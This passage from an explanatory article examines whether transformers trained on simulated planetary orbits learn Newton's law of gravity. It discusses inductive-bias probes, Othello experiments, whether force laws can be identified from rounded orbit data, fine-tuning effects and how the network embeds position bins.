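A linear regression of the logarithm of the predicted force on log m₁, log m₂ and log r would estimate three exponents, which are 1, 1 and −2 in Newton's law. A poor predictor might give 0.1, 0.7 and −0.4, which would show how far its predictions are from Newton's law and in which variables. The exponents would also change little from one random draw to another. The method would need positive predictions and could not discover a law of a different form, but the question here is how close the predictions are to a known law.

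### Two bodies of similar mass

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a simpler setting would give a better result. They pre-trained a new transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with ten passes through the data. They drew both masses from the same range, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² solar masses, and measured positions from the centre of mass, the point around which both bodies move. Both masses affect the recorded paths, so the transformer could in principle infer them. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the true outputs at two random points in each sequence and had it predict the outputs at the remaining points.

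Symbolic regression on the predicted force sizes gave

F ∝ m₁ / e^r

This formula is still wrong, but it is much closer to a force law than the formulas in the table. Its force grows in proportion to one of the masses and falls as the bodies move apart. It leaves out the second mass, which varies by a factor of 100, so unlike Newton's force it can change when the two bodies swap places. It also falls with distance at the wrong rate. Between 1 and 2 AU, the formula's force drops by a factor of 2.7, while the true force drops by a factor of 4. Between 1 and 10 AU, the formula's force drops by a factor of about 8,100, while the true force drops by a factor of 100. The formula therefore gives a force of practically zero for most of the simulated pairs. This adds little to the penalty, which counts absolute errors, because distant pairs pull on each other only weakly.

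The new setting may also have made the recorded orbits less informative. The two bodies have a combined mass of about 0.01 solar masses, so they move much more slowly than a planet around a star. At a separation of 21 AU, two bodies of average mass take about 960 years to orbit each other, and each moves about 0.0013 AU in a week. If the researchers kept the bins and time intervals of the main experiment, as their description implies, a body in a weekly sequence would stay in the same bin for about eleven weeks at a time. Even over six months, it would cross only two or three bins. The transformer would receive long runs of repeated tokens and could predict the next position almost perfectly without estimating the acceleration.

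## How do you test whether a model extrapolates from Newton's variables?

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on a planet's Newtonian state. In the force experiments, the labels also varied widely in size and the search for formulas was unstable. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a more general test as well, which they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the transformer on many small datasets whose outputs were made-up functions of the state, then checked whether it made similar predictions for new orbits with similar states.

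### Why use made-up tasks?

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a learner that does well on some kind of problem must tend towards certain functions and away from others. A world model also singles out certain functions, those whose output depends only on the state. The researchers therefore argue that a network that has learned the world model should tend towards those functions when it extrapolates.

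The theorem supports the claim that useful learners have biases, but it doesn't guarantee that a bias corresponds to a simple set of states. A bias includes both which inputs the learner treats as alike and how it lets the output change from one state to another. A network could use the right states and still extrapolate differently from a comparison model that prefers, say, straight lines. This matters for orbits because the researchers had to specify both parts of the bias.

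The team had earlier tested models only on their original task. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined the outputs of models for games, logic puzzles and navigation, and found that models that did well on existing checks could still have incoherent world models. In a thread about the newer work, Vafa (2025) wrote that the team now prefers to study behaviour on new tasks, because people want to use foundation models as tools for new problems.

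The probe has four steps:

1. The tester proposes a world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x).
2. The tester makes up many small datasets that are consistent with it. In each dataset the output is some function g of the state, y = g(φ(x)), and g changes from one dataset to the next.
3. The tester fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pre-trained network on each dataset.
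4. Every copy predicts the outputs for the same new inputs, and the tester compares the predictions for pairs of inputs.

The tester generally does not score these predictions as right or wrong, because many functions of the state can fit a small dataset. The comparison shows only whether the predictions depend on the state.

### Two scores for a finite number of states

The simplest case has a limited number of states and outputs that are either 0 or 1. Let m_D(x) be the prediction for input x from the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The inductive bias towards respecting state, or R-IB, is the probability that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction:

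R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

The inductive bias towards distinguishing state, or D-IB, is the probability that two inputs with different states get different predictions:

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Both probabilities are averages over datasets and over random pairs of inputs.

For example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line that has only two positions. An input is a list of moves, where R means right, L means left and S means stay, and the state is the walker's final position. The inputs RL and SS end at position 1, while RS and SR end at position 2. Each dataset labels two other inputs, RLS (position 1) and SRS (position 2). Three learners then predict the labels of RL, SS, RS and SR, in that order:

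| Labels for positions 1 and 2 | Learner that uses the position | Learner that uses the first move | Learner that gives one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 6/6 = 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 6/6 = 1 |
| D-IB | 1 − 4/12 = 0.67 | 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 | 1 − 12/12 = 0 |

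Each dataset has two pairs with the same position and four pairs with different positions, for totals of 6 and 12 comparisons. The learner that uses the first move fits both labelled examples in every dataset, because RLS starts with R and SRS starts with S. Its training error doesn't show the mistake, but its R-IB does. The learner that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so a tester needs both scores.

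The learner that uses the position doesn't reach a D-IB of 1, because the last dataset happens to give both positions the same label. With many random datasets this happens half the time, so the learner's D-IB would approach 0.5. So would the D-IB of a learner that guessed at random, so a high D-IB means little unless R-IB is high too.

The researchers rescale both scores. According to the caption of their results, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. In the appendix, they give 0 and 1 the opposite meanings, but they also write that larger values indicate a stronger bias towards the state, which agrees with the caption.

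### States that vary continuously

Two simulated planets almost never have exactly the same state, so the general version of the probe works with degrees of similarity. It measures how well one can predict the network's output for one input from its output for another. Vafa and colleagues call this the extrapolative predictability:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of the average over D of ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) )

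Here ℓ is a penalty for errors, and h is a function, chosen from a permitted family, that converts the prediction for x into a prediction for x′. For orbits, the researchers used the squared error and allowed no conversion, so I is minus the average squared difference between each copy's predictions for x and x′. Suppose three fine-tuned copies predict 0.2, 1.0 and −0.4 for one orbit, and 0.5, 0.9 and −0.1 for another. The squared differences are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.09, so I is about −0.063. I would be zero if every copy made the same prediction for both orbits.

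As in the force experiments, the oracle receives the true state. Here it chooses, for each dataset, the best-fitting function of the state from a permitted set G, such as all linear functions:

m*_D = the g in G with the smallest average of ℓ( g(φ(x)), y ) over the examples in D

Its predictions have an extrapolative predictability of their own, I*, given by the same formula with m*_D in place of m_D. The tester groups pairs of inputs by their I* and averages the network's I in each group:

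IB(s₁, s₂) = average of I(x, x′) over pairs with s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂

Plotting these averages against the oracle's values gives a curve similar to a calibration curve. If the network extrapolates like the oracle, the points lie on the 45-degree line. When outputs are 0 or 1 and the set of states is finite, I* takes only two values, one for pairs with the same state and one for all other pairs. The curve then reduces to R-IB and D-IB.

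The published definition groups pairs by minus a squared error, which can never be positive, yet its groups start at zero and go up. In the appendix, the researchers instead group pairs by the ordinary distance between the oracle's predictions, so zero means identical predictions and larger values mean less similar ones.

Points can fall off the line for several reasons. If a network's predictions varied with the state exactly as the oracle's did, but half as much, every distance would be halved and the points would lie on a line with half the slope. Too few fine-tuning steps could have this effect. A network whose predictions did not depend on the state would produce a flat line. A rank correlation between the network's distances and the oracle's would help distinguish these cases, because it does not depend on scale.

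### The orbit test

The researchers created 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Every example came from a different sequence and paired the positions up to some moment with a single output. The output was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the Newtonian state, presumably two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. For each dataset, they drew 50 random sets of weights and kept the set that best preserved the distances between states, so that examples with similar states had similar outputs.

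They then fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer, one per dataset, and had each predict the outputs for the same held-out inputs. They sampled 2,000 of these inputs, computed the distance between the oracle's predictions for every pair, and divided the range of distances into 20 equal bins. They tried two oracles, a linear function of the state and a small neural network with two hidden layers of five units, and got similar results.

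The linear oracle's predictions are practically the true outputs, because 100 exact examples are more than enough to find six weights. In this case there is a right answer, and the test measures whether the transformer can learn a linear function of the state from 100 labels.

Vafa and colleagues describe the match with the oracle as poor. The transformer's outputs could be close together for orbits with very different states, and far apart for orbits with nearly the same state. They show this in a plot but give no summary number. They also report no result for an untrained transformer on the orbit test, although they include that control in their other experiments, so one can't tell whether pre-training on 10 million solar systems brought the network any closer to the oracle.

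What the failure means also depends on how the researchers scaled the state, which they don't specify. In units of AU, years and solar masses, position accounts for about 98% of the total variance of the six numbers across the simulated systems. Velocity accounts for most of the rest, and the planet's mass contributes almost nothing. With that scaling, the made-up outputs would be little more than weighted sums of x and y. The transformer receives both coordinates in its latest tokens, so it would need hardly any physics, only a way to turn bin labels back into coordinates. The distorted layout of space that *From Kepler to Newton* found in the transformer's token vectors could explain much of the poor score.

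If the researchers instead put all six numbers on a common scale, the planet's mass would count as much as any other number. A light planet's mass has no detectable effect on its recorded orbit, so no model that receives only positions could fully match the oracle. A second oracle that receives only what one can calculate from the recorded positions would give a fairer upper limit.

The experiment with two bodies of similar mass partly addresses this problem, because both masses affect the recorded paths. The standard probe gave nearly identical results for the transformer trained on these systems. The researchers then tried the easier version, with two labelled points in each sequence, which could help the network because the masses add the same constant to the weighted sum throughout an orbit. The plotted points still clustered away from the 45-degree line. This is better evidence against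 a Newtonian bias than the main test, although slow bodies produce long runs of repeated tokens, which give the network little to learn from in pre-training.

### Walks on a line and games of Othello

The researchers also applied the probe to walks on a line with two to five positions, and to Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. After pre-training, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line with five positions and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Its R-IB and D-IB were 0.48 and 0.68 on the line, compared with 0.27 and 0.74 for an untrained transformer. In Othello they were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 without pre-training. Four other kinds of network also had weak biases towards the Othello board, though all did better than the transformer on the longer lines. The networks tended to treat different boards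 as the same if they allowed the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. They also fine-tuned the networks on three new tasks, such as judging which colour has more tiles, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between the probe's scores and performance on these tasks.

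These correlations do not support the researchers' conclusion that networks with better scores transfer better. The researchers combine the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report the correlations without a sign. The correlations can be reproduced from the published tables using all ten networks, five pre-trained and five untrained, and a higher ratio then goes with worse performance. This is largely due to one untrained network that did badly on all three tasks. Its R-IB is only 0.23, but its D-IB is 0.99, so its ratio is about 23, while the other nine ratios lie between 1.4 and 4.5. R-IB alone has the expected relation, with correlations of about −0.5 to −0.75 with the error on the new tasks, so there is some link between the probe and transfer, but it is weaker than the published correlations suggest.

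The finding about legal moves is better supported. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) offers an explanation for it. The paper separates the training signal that shapes a network's internal representation of each Othello square into three parts. One part comes directly from predicting the next move. Another comes from later predictions, which can use the same information through attention. The last comes from applying the same parameters at every point in the game, which makes the network compute a feature even where it isn't needed.

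The direct part helped the network represent squares that affect the legal next moves, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 12.4 on the researchers' scale of influence. It had no clear effect on the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7), whose representation depended on the indirect parts. A network trained this way represents the board, but less reliably where the next move doesn't depend on it. A network trained on orbits could likewise represent a quantity less reliably if it barely affects the next position.

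### Who chooses the states?

You can only test a network against a world model that someone has proposed, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that you can test several candidates, as they did with boards grouped by legal moves, and they call for methods that would find a network's states automatically.

For orbits, Kepler's description is the obvious alternative to Newton's. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu objects that world models are not unique. People can catch a ball without integrating Newton's equations, and a network can predict a planet's path by continuing its ellipse. If only one task is available, several world models may do equally well.

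The objection is especially strong for this probe because of how it handles continuous states. The researchers argue that the probe depends only on whether two states are equal, so an equivalent description of the states would give the same result. This holds for the two finite-state scores, but the orbit test uses linear functions of the state and distances between predictions, and both depend on the choice of variables.

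Consider two planets at the same point, 1 AU from a star like the sun, moving in the same direction at 8.5 and 8.7 AU per year. Their Newtonian states are almost the same, but the slower planet has a semi-major axis of 5.9 AU and a period of 14 years, and the faster one has a semi-major axis of 12.1 AU and a period of 42 years. A planet's position and velocity and the star's mass determine the ellipse and the planet's place on it, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But a learner that extrapolated smoothly in the size and shape of the ellipse could give these two planets very different outputs, which would lower its score on the probe. To test Liu's suggestion, one could repeat the probe with outputs that are linear in the ellipse's properties and see whether the transformer comes closer to an oracle that uses those properties.

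### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò and colleagues published the most direct criticism of the method. They blame fine-tuning for the errors in the predicted forces. When they replicated the force experiment, the activations in the network's deeper layers no longer resembled the original ones after full fine-tuning. Among the neurons that changed most, those that tracked the planet's speed and distance did so less well afterwards, while the encoding of mass survived. The correlation between predicted and true forces was 0.05 with full fine-tuning, 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer, and 0.91 with a linear probe on the frozen network.

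A good result after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a network knew the physics before, either. In a simulation of a supernova, the pre-trained networks predicted the next state badly, and a linear probe failed to recover the internal energy from their activations, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but Internò and colleagues conclude that it did so by teaching the networks the task from scratch.

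The replication covers the force predictions but not the 100 synthetic datasets. It fine-tuned on data from a single star mass with a high learning rate, so the original probe could have damaged the network less. With 100 examples per dataset, there is less to fit but also less to keep the network's 109 million parameters from changing in unhelpful ways.

Vafa and colleagues partly answer this in their original paper by explaining that the probe measures how a network learns, not what it stores. Someone who adapts a foundation model to a new problem usually fine-tunes it, and if fine-tuning erases the physics the network had learned, that physics was no use for the purpose. This is a good defence of the probe as a practical test. But it also means the score depends on the fine-tuning recipe as well as the network, so a different recipe might give a different score.

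The researchers' own checks on Othello show that the scores can depend heavily on the number of labelled examples used in fine-tuning. Increasing the examples from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. With few labels, the network gave most boards the same answer. With many, it gave different answers more often, even for identical boards. Increasing the fine-tuning steps from 10 to 500 had a smaller effect, lowering R-IB from 0.78 to 0.71 and raising D-IB from 0.59 to 0.63. The researchers report no such checks for orbits, where the probe supplied one label per sequence. By comparison, *Where Structure Enters a World Model* adapts a similar orbit network to forces with 25 labels per orbit and 1,000 updates of all its parameters.

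### Would a linear probe be better?

A linear probe leaves the network unchanged, which avoids the problem of fine-tuning. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) uses simple probes on frozen networks for this reason, citing Internò and colleagues. But the network may not use a quantity that a probe can read, and a linear probe's result can also depend on how the tester describes the state. In Othello, earlier researchers got different results depending on whether they described each tile by its colour or by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

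A network may not use all the information available to it. In an experiment by Vakalis, a network could obtain a variable from single images or, with more difficulty, from changes over time. It relied on the single images even when losing the changes over time would have increased training error more, contrary to Vakalis's prediction. It could still learn the variable from changes over time when it had no alternative. Vakalis had to remove each source and observe the effect to find out which one the network used.

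The probe's poor score and the readable forces that Internò and colleagues found can therefore both be correct. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* reports that when a language model can extract one feature much more easily than another, fine-tuning can settle on the easier one and never use the harder one, even if the harder one can be decoded from the activations. For orbits, many features may fit 100 labels, and the transformer may settle on features of the sequence that are easier to extract than the planet's velocity or its star's mass. In that case, the probe's score would show that the network doesn't rely on Newton's variables when it has few examples, but not that it lacks them.

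## Do the recorded orbits contain enough information to fix the force law?

A force law is identifiable when the observations are enough to single it out. If two laws produce the same recorded positions, no learner can use those positions to choose between them, so the transformer's wrong forces could come from a gap in the data instead of a failure to learn. Vafa and colleagues' orbits determine how a planet's acceleration depends on distance, but not the planet's mass, and rounding makes the pull of gravity hard to see over short stretches of a path.

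### Two laws with the same circular orbit

Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a linear spring, whose pull grows in proportion to distance. If the two forces are equal at 1 AU, a planet that starts there with the right sideways speed follows the same circle at the same speed under either law, because it never reaches a distance where the forces differ. Even a noiseless record of any length can't distinguish the two laws, so a guess between them is right 50% of the time. Any blend of the two laws also gives the same circle.

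A different start separates them. Yuan and Liu release the object from rest at twice the radius, where gravity has a quarter of its original strength and the spring has twice its original strength. If the circle is the Earth's orbit, their standard measurement comes about 23 days after the release. By then the object has fallen from 2 AU to 1.980 AU under gravity and to 1.842 AU under the spring, a gap of 0.138 AU. They assume that each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 AU. The best rule is to average the measurements from n releases and pick the law with the nearer prediction, which fails with probability

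Φ(−√n × gap / (2 × 0.1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This comes to 0.245 after one release and 0.003 after 16.

The number of releases needed to tell the two laws apart depends strongly on when the position is measured. After 12 days, the predicted positions differ by only 0.035 AU, and it takes 179 releases to bring the error down to 1%. After 35 days, they differ by 0.304 AU, and three releases are enough. But from a starting distance of about 1.03 AU, both laws predict the same position after 35 days, so repeating that measurement never helps. A second reading halfway through can distinguish the laws in principle, but the predictions differ by only 0.003 AU at that point, so reaching 1% error would take 22,772 releases.

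### Why stretched orbits settle the choice

An exact, timed path gives a planet's acceleration at every point without assuming a force law. Most orbits in the 2025 dataset are not circles, so the planet's distance from its star varies. With semi-major axis a and eccentricity e, it ranges from a(1 − e) to a(1 + e). At the dataset's average eccentricity of 0.22, the Newtonian acceleration is 2.4 times as large at the nearest point as at the farthest. At an eccentricity of 0.5, it is nine times as large.

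An elongated orbit gives the same kind of information about the force law as Yuan and Liu's release. At its farthest point, a planet with an eccentricity of 0.5 has only 71% of the speed it would need for a circular orbit, so it falls inwards. If that point is 1 AU from a sun-like star, gravity brings the planet to within 0.33 AU of the star. A spring-like force with the same strength at 1 AU would bring it no closer than 0.71 AU. These two closest distances differ by 26 of the bins used by Vafa and colleagues.

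The shape of the path also helps identify the force law. *Exactly Conservative Integrators*, a paper on numerical methods, states that the orientation of the orbit drifts under any central force other than gravity's inverse square. A spring force is an exception because it also produces a closed ellipse, but the star is then at the centre of the ellipse instead of at a focus.

About one simulated planet in twenty has a nearly circular orbit, with an eccentricity below 0.01, and its path alone shows almost nothing about how the star's pull changes with distance. But nine systems in ten have at least two planets, so its orbital period can usually be compared with that of another planet around the same star. Under a spring law, all planets of a star would have the same period, whereas the periods in the data follow Kepler's third law.

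### What a limited number of orbits leaves open

Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025), in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, prove a result that seems to suggest the opposite. If a system has a conserved quantity, one that stays constant during the motion, then no finite number of paths is enough to determine its equation of motion among all analytic ones. An analytic function is, roughly, one that a power series describes near every point.

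For a planet, one can write down a rival law explicitly. Let L be the planet's angular momentum per unit of mass, which stays constant under any force that points at the star, and let L₀ be its value on the recorded orbit. Then take

acceleration = −G M r / |r|³ × (1 + k(L − L₀))

On the recorded orbit L equals L₀, so the last factor is 1 and the path is the same for every value of k. For any other L and nonzero k, the planet moves as if its star had a different mass. Recording a second planet with angular momentum L₁ rules out this force law, but not one with k(L − L₀)(L − L₁) in the factor. Multiplying that term by (L − Lᵢ) for each additional planet, where Lᵢ is that planet's angular momentum, gives a rival law that fits any finite number of recorded planets.

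Similar problems exist outside astronomy. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of a wave that satisfies both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a standard description of waves in shallow water, and a much simpler equation for a pattern moving at constant speed. A search for the simplest equation would therefore return the wrong one. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) works out when several observed solutions together determine an equation, and how many are needed.

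Shumaylov and colleagues cite the 2025 orbit experiment as an example of models that fit their data but lack physical reality. But their theorem is a weak explanation for that result, because they explicitly leave aside what becomes possible when there are many starting conditions that fill the space of possible states. Vafa and colleagues' 10 million systems contain about 55 million orbits, so a rival law would have to agree with Newton's on all of them and differ only in the narrow gaps between the orbits.

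A modest assumption also rules out these alternative laws. If the pull depends only on the star and the distance, one elongated orbit determines it at every distance the planet visits, and if the formula is also analytic, the orbit determines it everywhere. Shumaylov and colleagues similarly conclude that determining the equation of a non-chaotic system requires prior knowledge, such as a conservation law. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in starting conditions grow quickly, and a single path can pass through enough states to determine the equation. Each simulated planet instead repeats the same ellipse forever.

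No one built such an assumption into the transformer. Its inductive bias had to do that work.

### The invisible planet mass

The orbits determine accelerations, but the researchers asked the transformer to predict forces. The force on a planet depends on its mass, which cancels out of the planet's own motion. Newton checked this cancellation with pendulums to about one part in a thousand. Two planets on the same ellipse around the same star, with masses of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ solar masses, produce identical token sequences, but the force on the heavier one is 10,000 times larger.

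The simulation may have computed the orbital period from the sum of the star's and planet's masses, as an exact treatment would. The recorded path would then depend on M + m, which differs from M by at most 0.2%, but one planet's path still wouldn't show how much of that sum is the planet's mass. So the path can give GM/r², but not the product m₁m₂ in the force.

One can calculate how well an ideal physicist would do with the paths alone. The simulation drew each planet's mass independently of its orbit, so the best guess under a squared-error penalty is the exact acceleration times the average planet mass, 1.09 × 10⁻⁴ solar masses. The share of the variation in force that this guess explains is at most

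(average of m)² / (average of m²) = 0.22

The physicist knows Newton's law perfectly, but an R² of 0.22 would look like a failure. A symbolic regression on the physicist's forces should return m₂/r², which omits the planet's mass.

The masses of real planets can be inferred from their pull on one another and on their moons. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a graph neural network, which computes an interaction for each pair of bodies, on 30 years of trajectories of the sun, the planets and the large moons. The researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation and the masses without assuming any mass in advance. Newton's laws of motion were built into the network, so comparing it with a plain transformer isn't fair, but its data were also richer. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, which removed the only evidence of a light planet's mass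 from their sequences.

### Ways around the missing mass

The two labelled positions that Vafa and colleagues supplied from each test sequence were their remedy for the missing mass. The sample prompt from their small test of language models shows how such a label works. A planet at (−26.06, −7.01) AU has a labelled force of 2.908 × 10⁻⁵, and its last listed position is (−20.28, −15.66). The squared distance falls from 728.3 to 656.5, so the inverse-square law gives

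2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 = 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

for the last position, with no need to know either mass. A spring law would give 2.76 × 10⁻⁵, so further labels on the same orbit would also show which law is right.

In that test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received 450 positions from each of five systems, along with ten force values per system. The prompt therefore contained enough information to determine the forces, but most of the models' predictions were poor. The values weren't labeled as forces in the prompt. The transformer in the main experiment received no force values as input.

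The solar system experiment with force arrows rescales the forces in a way that removes the mass. Hidden masses therefore can't explain the poorly predicted arrows, which makes identifiability less of a concern here than in the other force experiment. A small problem remains because the scale depends on the planet's closest approach in the whole sequence, while the transformer receives only the positions up to the current one. Early in a sequence, the correct arrow length can depend on positions the transformer hasn't received. This matters little for nearly circular orbits, and the first position is enough to determine the arrow's direction.

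When two bodies have similar masses, the product m₁m₂ can be calculated from their paths. *An introduction to the classical three-body problem* (2019) shows how to separate the steady motion of the centre of mass from the motion of one body relative to the other. The bodies' distances from the centre of mass are inversely proportional to their masses, and the relative motion gives the sum of the masses. Suppose the bodies stay 0.6 and 1.4 AU from the centre of mass and take 28.3 years to complete an orbit. They are 2 AU apart, so Kepler's ratio gives a total mass of 2³/28.3² = 0.01 solar masses, of which the closer body has 0.007 and the farther one 0.003. A transformer that received both paths therefore had enough information to determine the force without any labels. The formula the researchers recovered in this setting still left out one of the masses.

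### Gravity against the width of a bin

The argument so far assumes exact positions, but the transformer received positions rounded to numbered bins. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) studies the general problem of noisy data for equations that describe fields and waves, and gives thresholds beyond which noise prevents a reliable conclusion about whether the law is unique. Vafa and colleagues don't report how much of the gravitational signal remains after rounding, but one can calculate it from their grid and time steps.

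Three neighbouring positions reveal the acceleration through their second difference:

next position − 2 × middle position + previous position ≈ h² × acceleration

where h is the time step. For the Earth and a step of one week, this is the pull of 0.0145 AU from the worked example of the circular orbit, which is almost exactly the width of a bin (0.0143 AU). The pull falls with the square of the distance, and at 5 AU the shift is about a twenty-fifth of a bin.

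The table gives the true second difference, in bins, for circular orbits around a star like the sun.

| Distance from the star | Weekly steps | Six-month steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU | 1.0 | 280 |
| 5 AU | 0.041 | 27 |
| 10 AU | 0.010 | 6.9 |
| 21 AU | 0.0023 | 1.6 |
| 30 AU | 0.0011 | 0.77 |

Rounding adds a typical error of 1/√12 ≈ 0.29 bins to each coordinate of the three positions. The second difference counts the middle position twice, so its typical error is √(1 + 4 + 1) × 0.29 ≈ 0.71 bins in each coordinate.

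Even the Earth's weekly signal is barely larger than this error. Over seven successive weeks, starting from the point (1, 0), the Earth's x-coordinate falls into bins 3570, 3569, 3567, 3565, 3562, 3557 and 3552, and its y-coordinate into bins 3500, 3508, 3516, 3524, 3532, 3539 and 3546. The five second differences have lengths of 1, 0, 1, 2.2 and 0 bins, although the true length is always 1.0. In the simulated systems, only about 3% of planets orbit close enough to their star for a weekly second difference of one bin. For almost all the others, the force can't be detected from three neighbouring weekly points.

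Six-month steps are 26 times longer than one-week steps, so the signal is about 680 times stronger, and it exceeds one bin for almost 90% of the simulated planets. The rounding error is about a tenth of the signal at 10 AU and nearly as large as the signal at 30 AU. Close to the star, h² × acceleration is a poor approximation to the second difference. The Earth, for example, is on the far side of the sun after six months, so its second difference is 4 AU, while h² × acceleration is 9.9 AU. The approximation is about 10% too high at 2 AU and less than 1% too high at 5 AU. Three neighbouring six-month points therefore determine the force fairly well for planets from a few AU out to about 20 AU.

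### What a longer stretch of the path reveals

The sequence as a whole still contains information about the force after rounding. The second difference grows with the square of the time between the points, so a learner can get a larger signal by comparing positions that are farther apart. At 5 AU, the second difference is one bin for weekly positions five weeks apart and about 25 bins for those 25 weeks apart.

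Even an unfavourable sequence contains enough information to fix the force law. The planet 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses has 100 weekly positions that cover only about 3% of its orbit when it has nine companions. Between neighbouring points, gravity shifts it by less than a hundredth of a bin. But the second difference of an early, a middle and a late position, 49 weeks apart, is about 15 bins, which gives the acceleration to within about 5%. Fitting a smooth curve to all 100 points reduces the error to about 1%, if the rounding errors are independent. The planet's distance from the star hardly changes over this short arc, but the ten planets orbit the same star at different distances, so comparing their accelerations tests the inverse-square law.

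Rounding also limits how well anyone can predict from the two latest positions alone. The Newtonian formula doubles the latest position and subtracts the previous one, so with rounded positions its mean squared error is at least 4 + 1 = 5 times the error from rounding one coordinate, even if the star's mass is known exactly. The transformer's one-step error in the main results was less than three times that rounding error, so it must have used more than two positions. In the separate results for six-month intervals, the error was about 15 times the rounding error, which doesn't support the same inference. *From Kepler to Newton* found lower prediction errors with longer contexts and attributes this to a method based on the whole path handling noise better than one based on local forces.

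The data in that paper also differ in that every orbit has the same value of GM, so a network can store it during training, and two exact positions then determine the next one. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varies by a factor of ten across systems, so two exact positions still leave a tenfold range of possible accelerations. A learner needs at least a third position, or another planet of the same star, to narrow the range.

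## Would more data or a larger model have helped?

On the evidence so far, more data or a larger model probably wouldn't have helped much. Vafa and colleagues trained only one size of network on their simulated solar systems, so we can't tell from their results whether scale matters. They released the trained network, and Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and Andreas Tolias of Stanford University examined it in *From Kepler to Newton*. The Stanford team traced part of the network's trouble to the division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins. In their smaller experiments, using fewer bins, or none, helped far more than widening the network.

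### How the network stores position

The model represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, called its embedding. The embeddings start out random, and training has to arrange them to reflect where the bins lie in space. The Stanford researchers call a good arrangement a spatial map. They tested for one by fitting a linear probe to the embeddings, which gave an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate.

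This is a much rougher map than the number suggests. Coordinates spread evenly over 100 AU have a standard deviation of 28.9 AU, and the fit leaves 14% of their variance unexplained. Its typical error is therefore

28.9 × √0.14 = 10.8 AU

or about 750 bins. A fit that recovered only the sign of the coordinate, giving 25 AU for every bin on one side of the star and −25 AU for every bin on the other, would already have an R² of 0.75. The researchers' drawing of a circular orbit fits this picture. When they plotted the orbit using the fitted directions, it broke up into four clouds of points, one per quadrant, and the order within each cloud was mostly lost.

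Gravity depends on distance, which has to be calculated from x and y. For a planet 30 AU from its star along the x-axis, an error of 11 AU in x puts it at 19 or 41 AU. The inverse-square law then gives a force about 2.5 times or half the correct value. For a planet at 5 AU, the same error is about twice the distance, so the estimated position can fall on the wrong side of the star and the force can point the wrong way.

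A poor map also makes it harder to learn from a few labels. If the network learns the force for a planet in bin 3850, what it learns applies to bin 3851 only if the two bins have similar embeddings. With continuous coordinates, nearby positions are already similar inputs. In the solar-system experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on about eighty labelled points, so most bins never appeared with a label.

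A linear fit can miss information that the embeddings hold in another form, so the Stanford researchers go too far in calling the poor map a deal breaker for learning gravity. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the integers from 0 to 999 from the embeddings of language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. A probe built on sine and cosine waves consistently did better than a linear one and recovered almost every number in nearly all of the models. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports the same wave-like pattern in every layer of six language models.

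The orbit network also predicts the next position to within about half a bin, even though half of its training sequences have gaps of six months. It could hardly do this if it had lost the fine differences between bins. Internò and colleagues used a linear probe to recover fairly accurate forces from a pre-trained orbit network, so later layers can evidently make up for much of the disorder in the embeddings.

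Still, the quality of embeddings can affect what a network computes. In a small Llama model, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of four numbers that their probe had decoded incorrectly, to match the pattern of the other numbers' embeddings. Errors on additions involving those four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. For orbits, the embeddings are probably one obstacle among several.

### How the map improves with data

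To find out what a good map requires, the Stanford researchers used a simpler task that they could repeat many times. They generated sine waves of random height, frequency and starting point, recorded 100 values from each and rounded the values into bins. They then trained small transformers, with two layers and 32 numbers per embedding, to predict the next bin. With D for the number of training tokens and V for the number of bins, their results follow the formula

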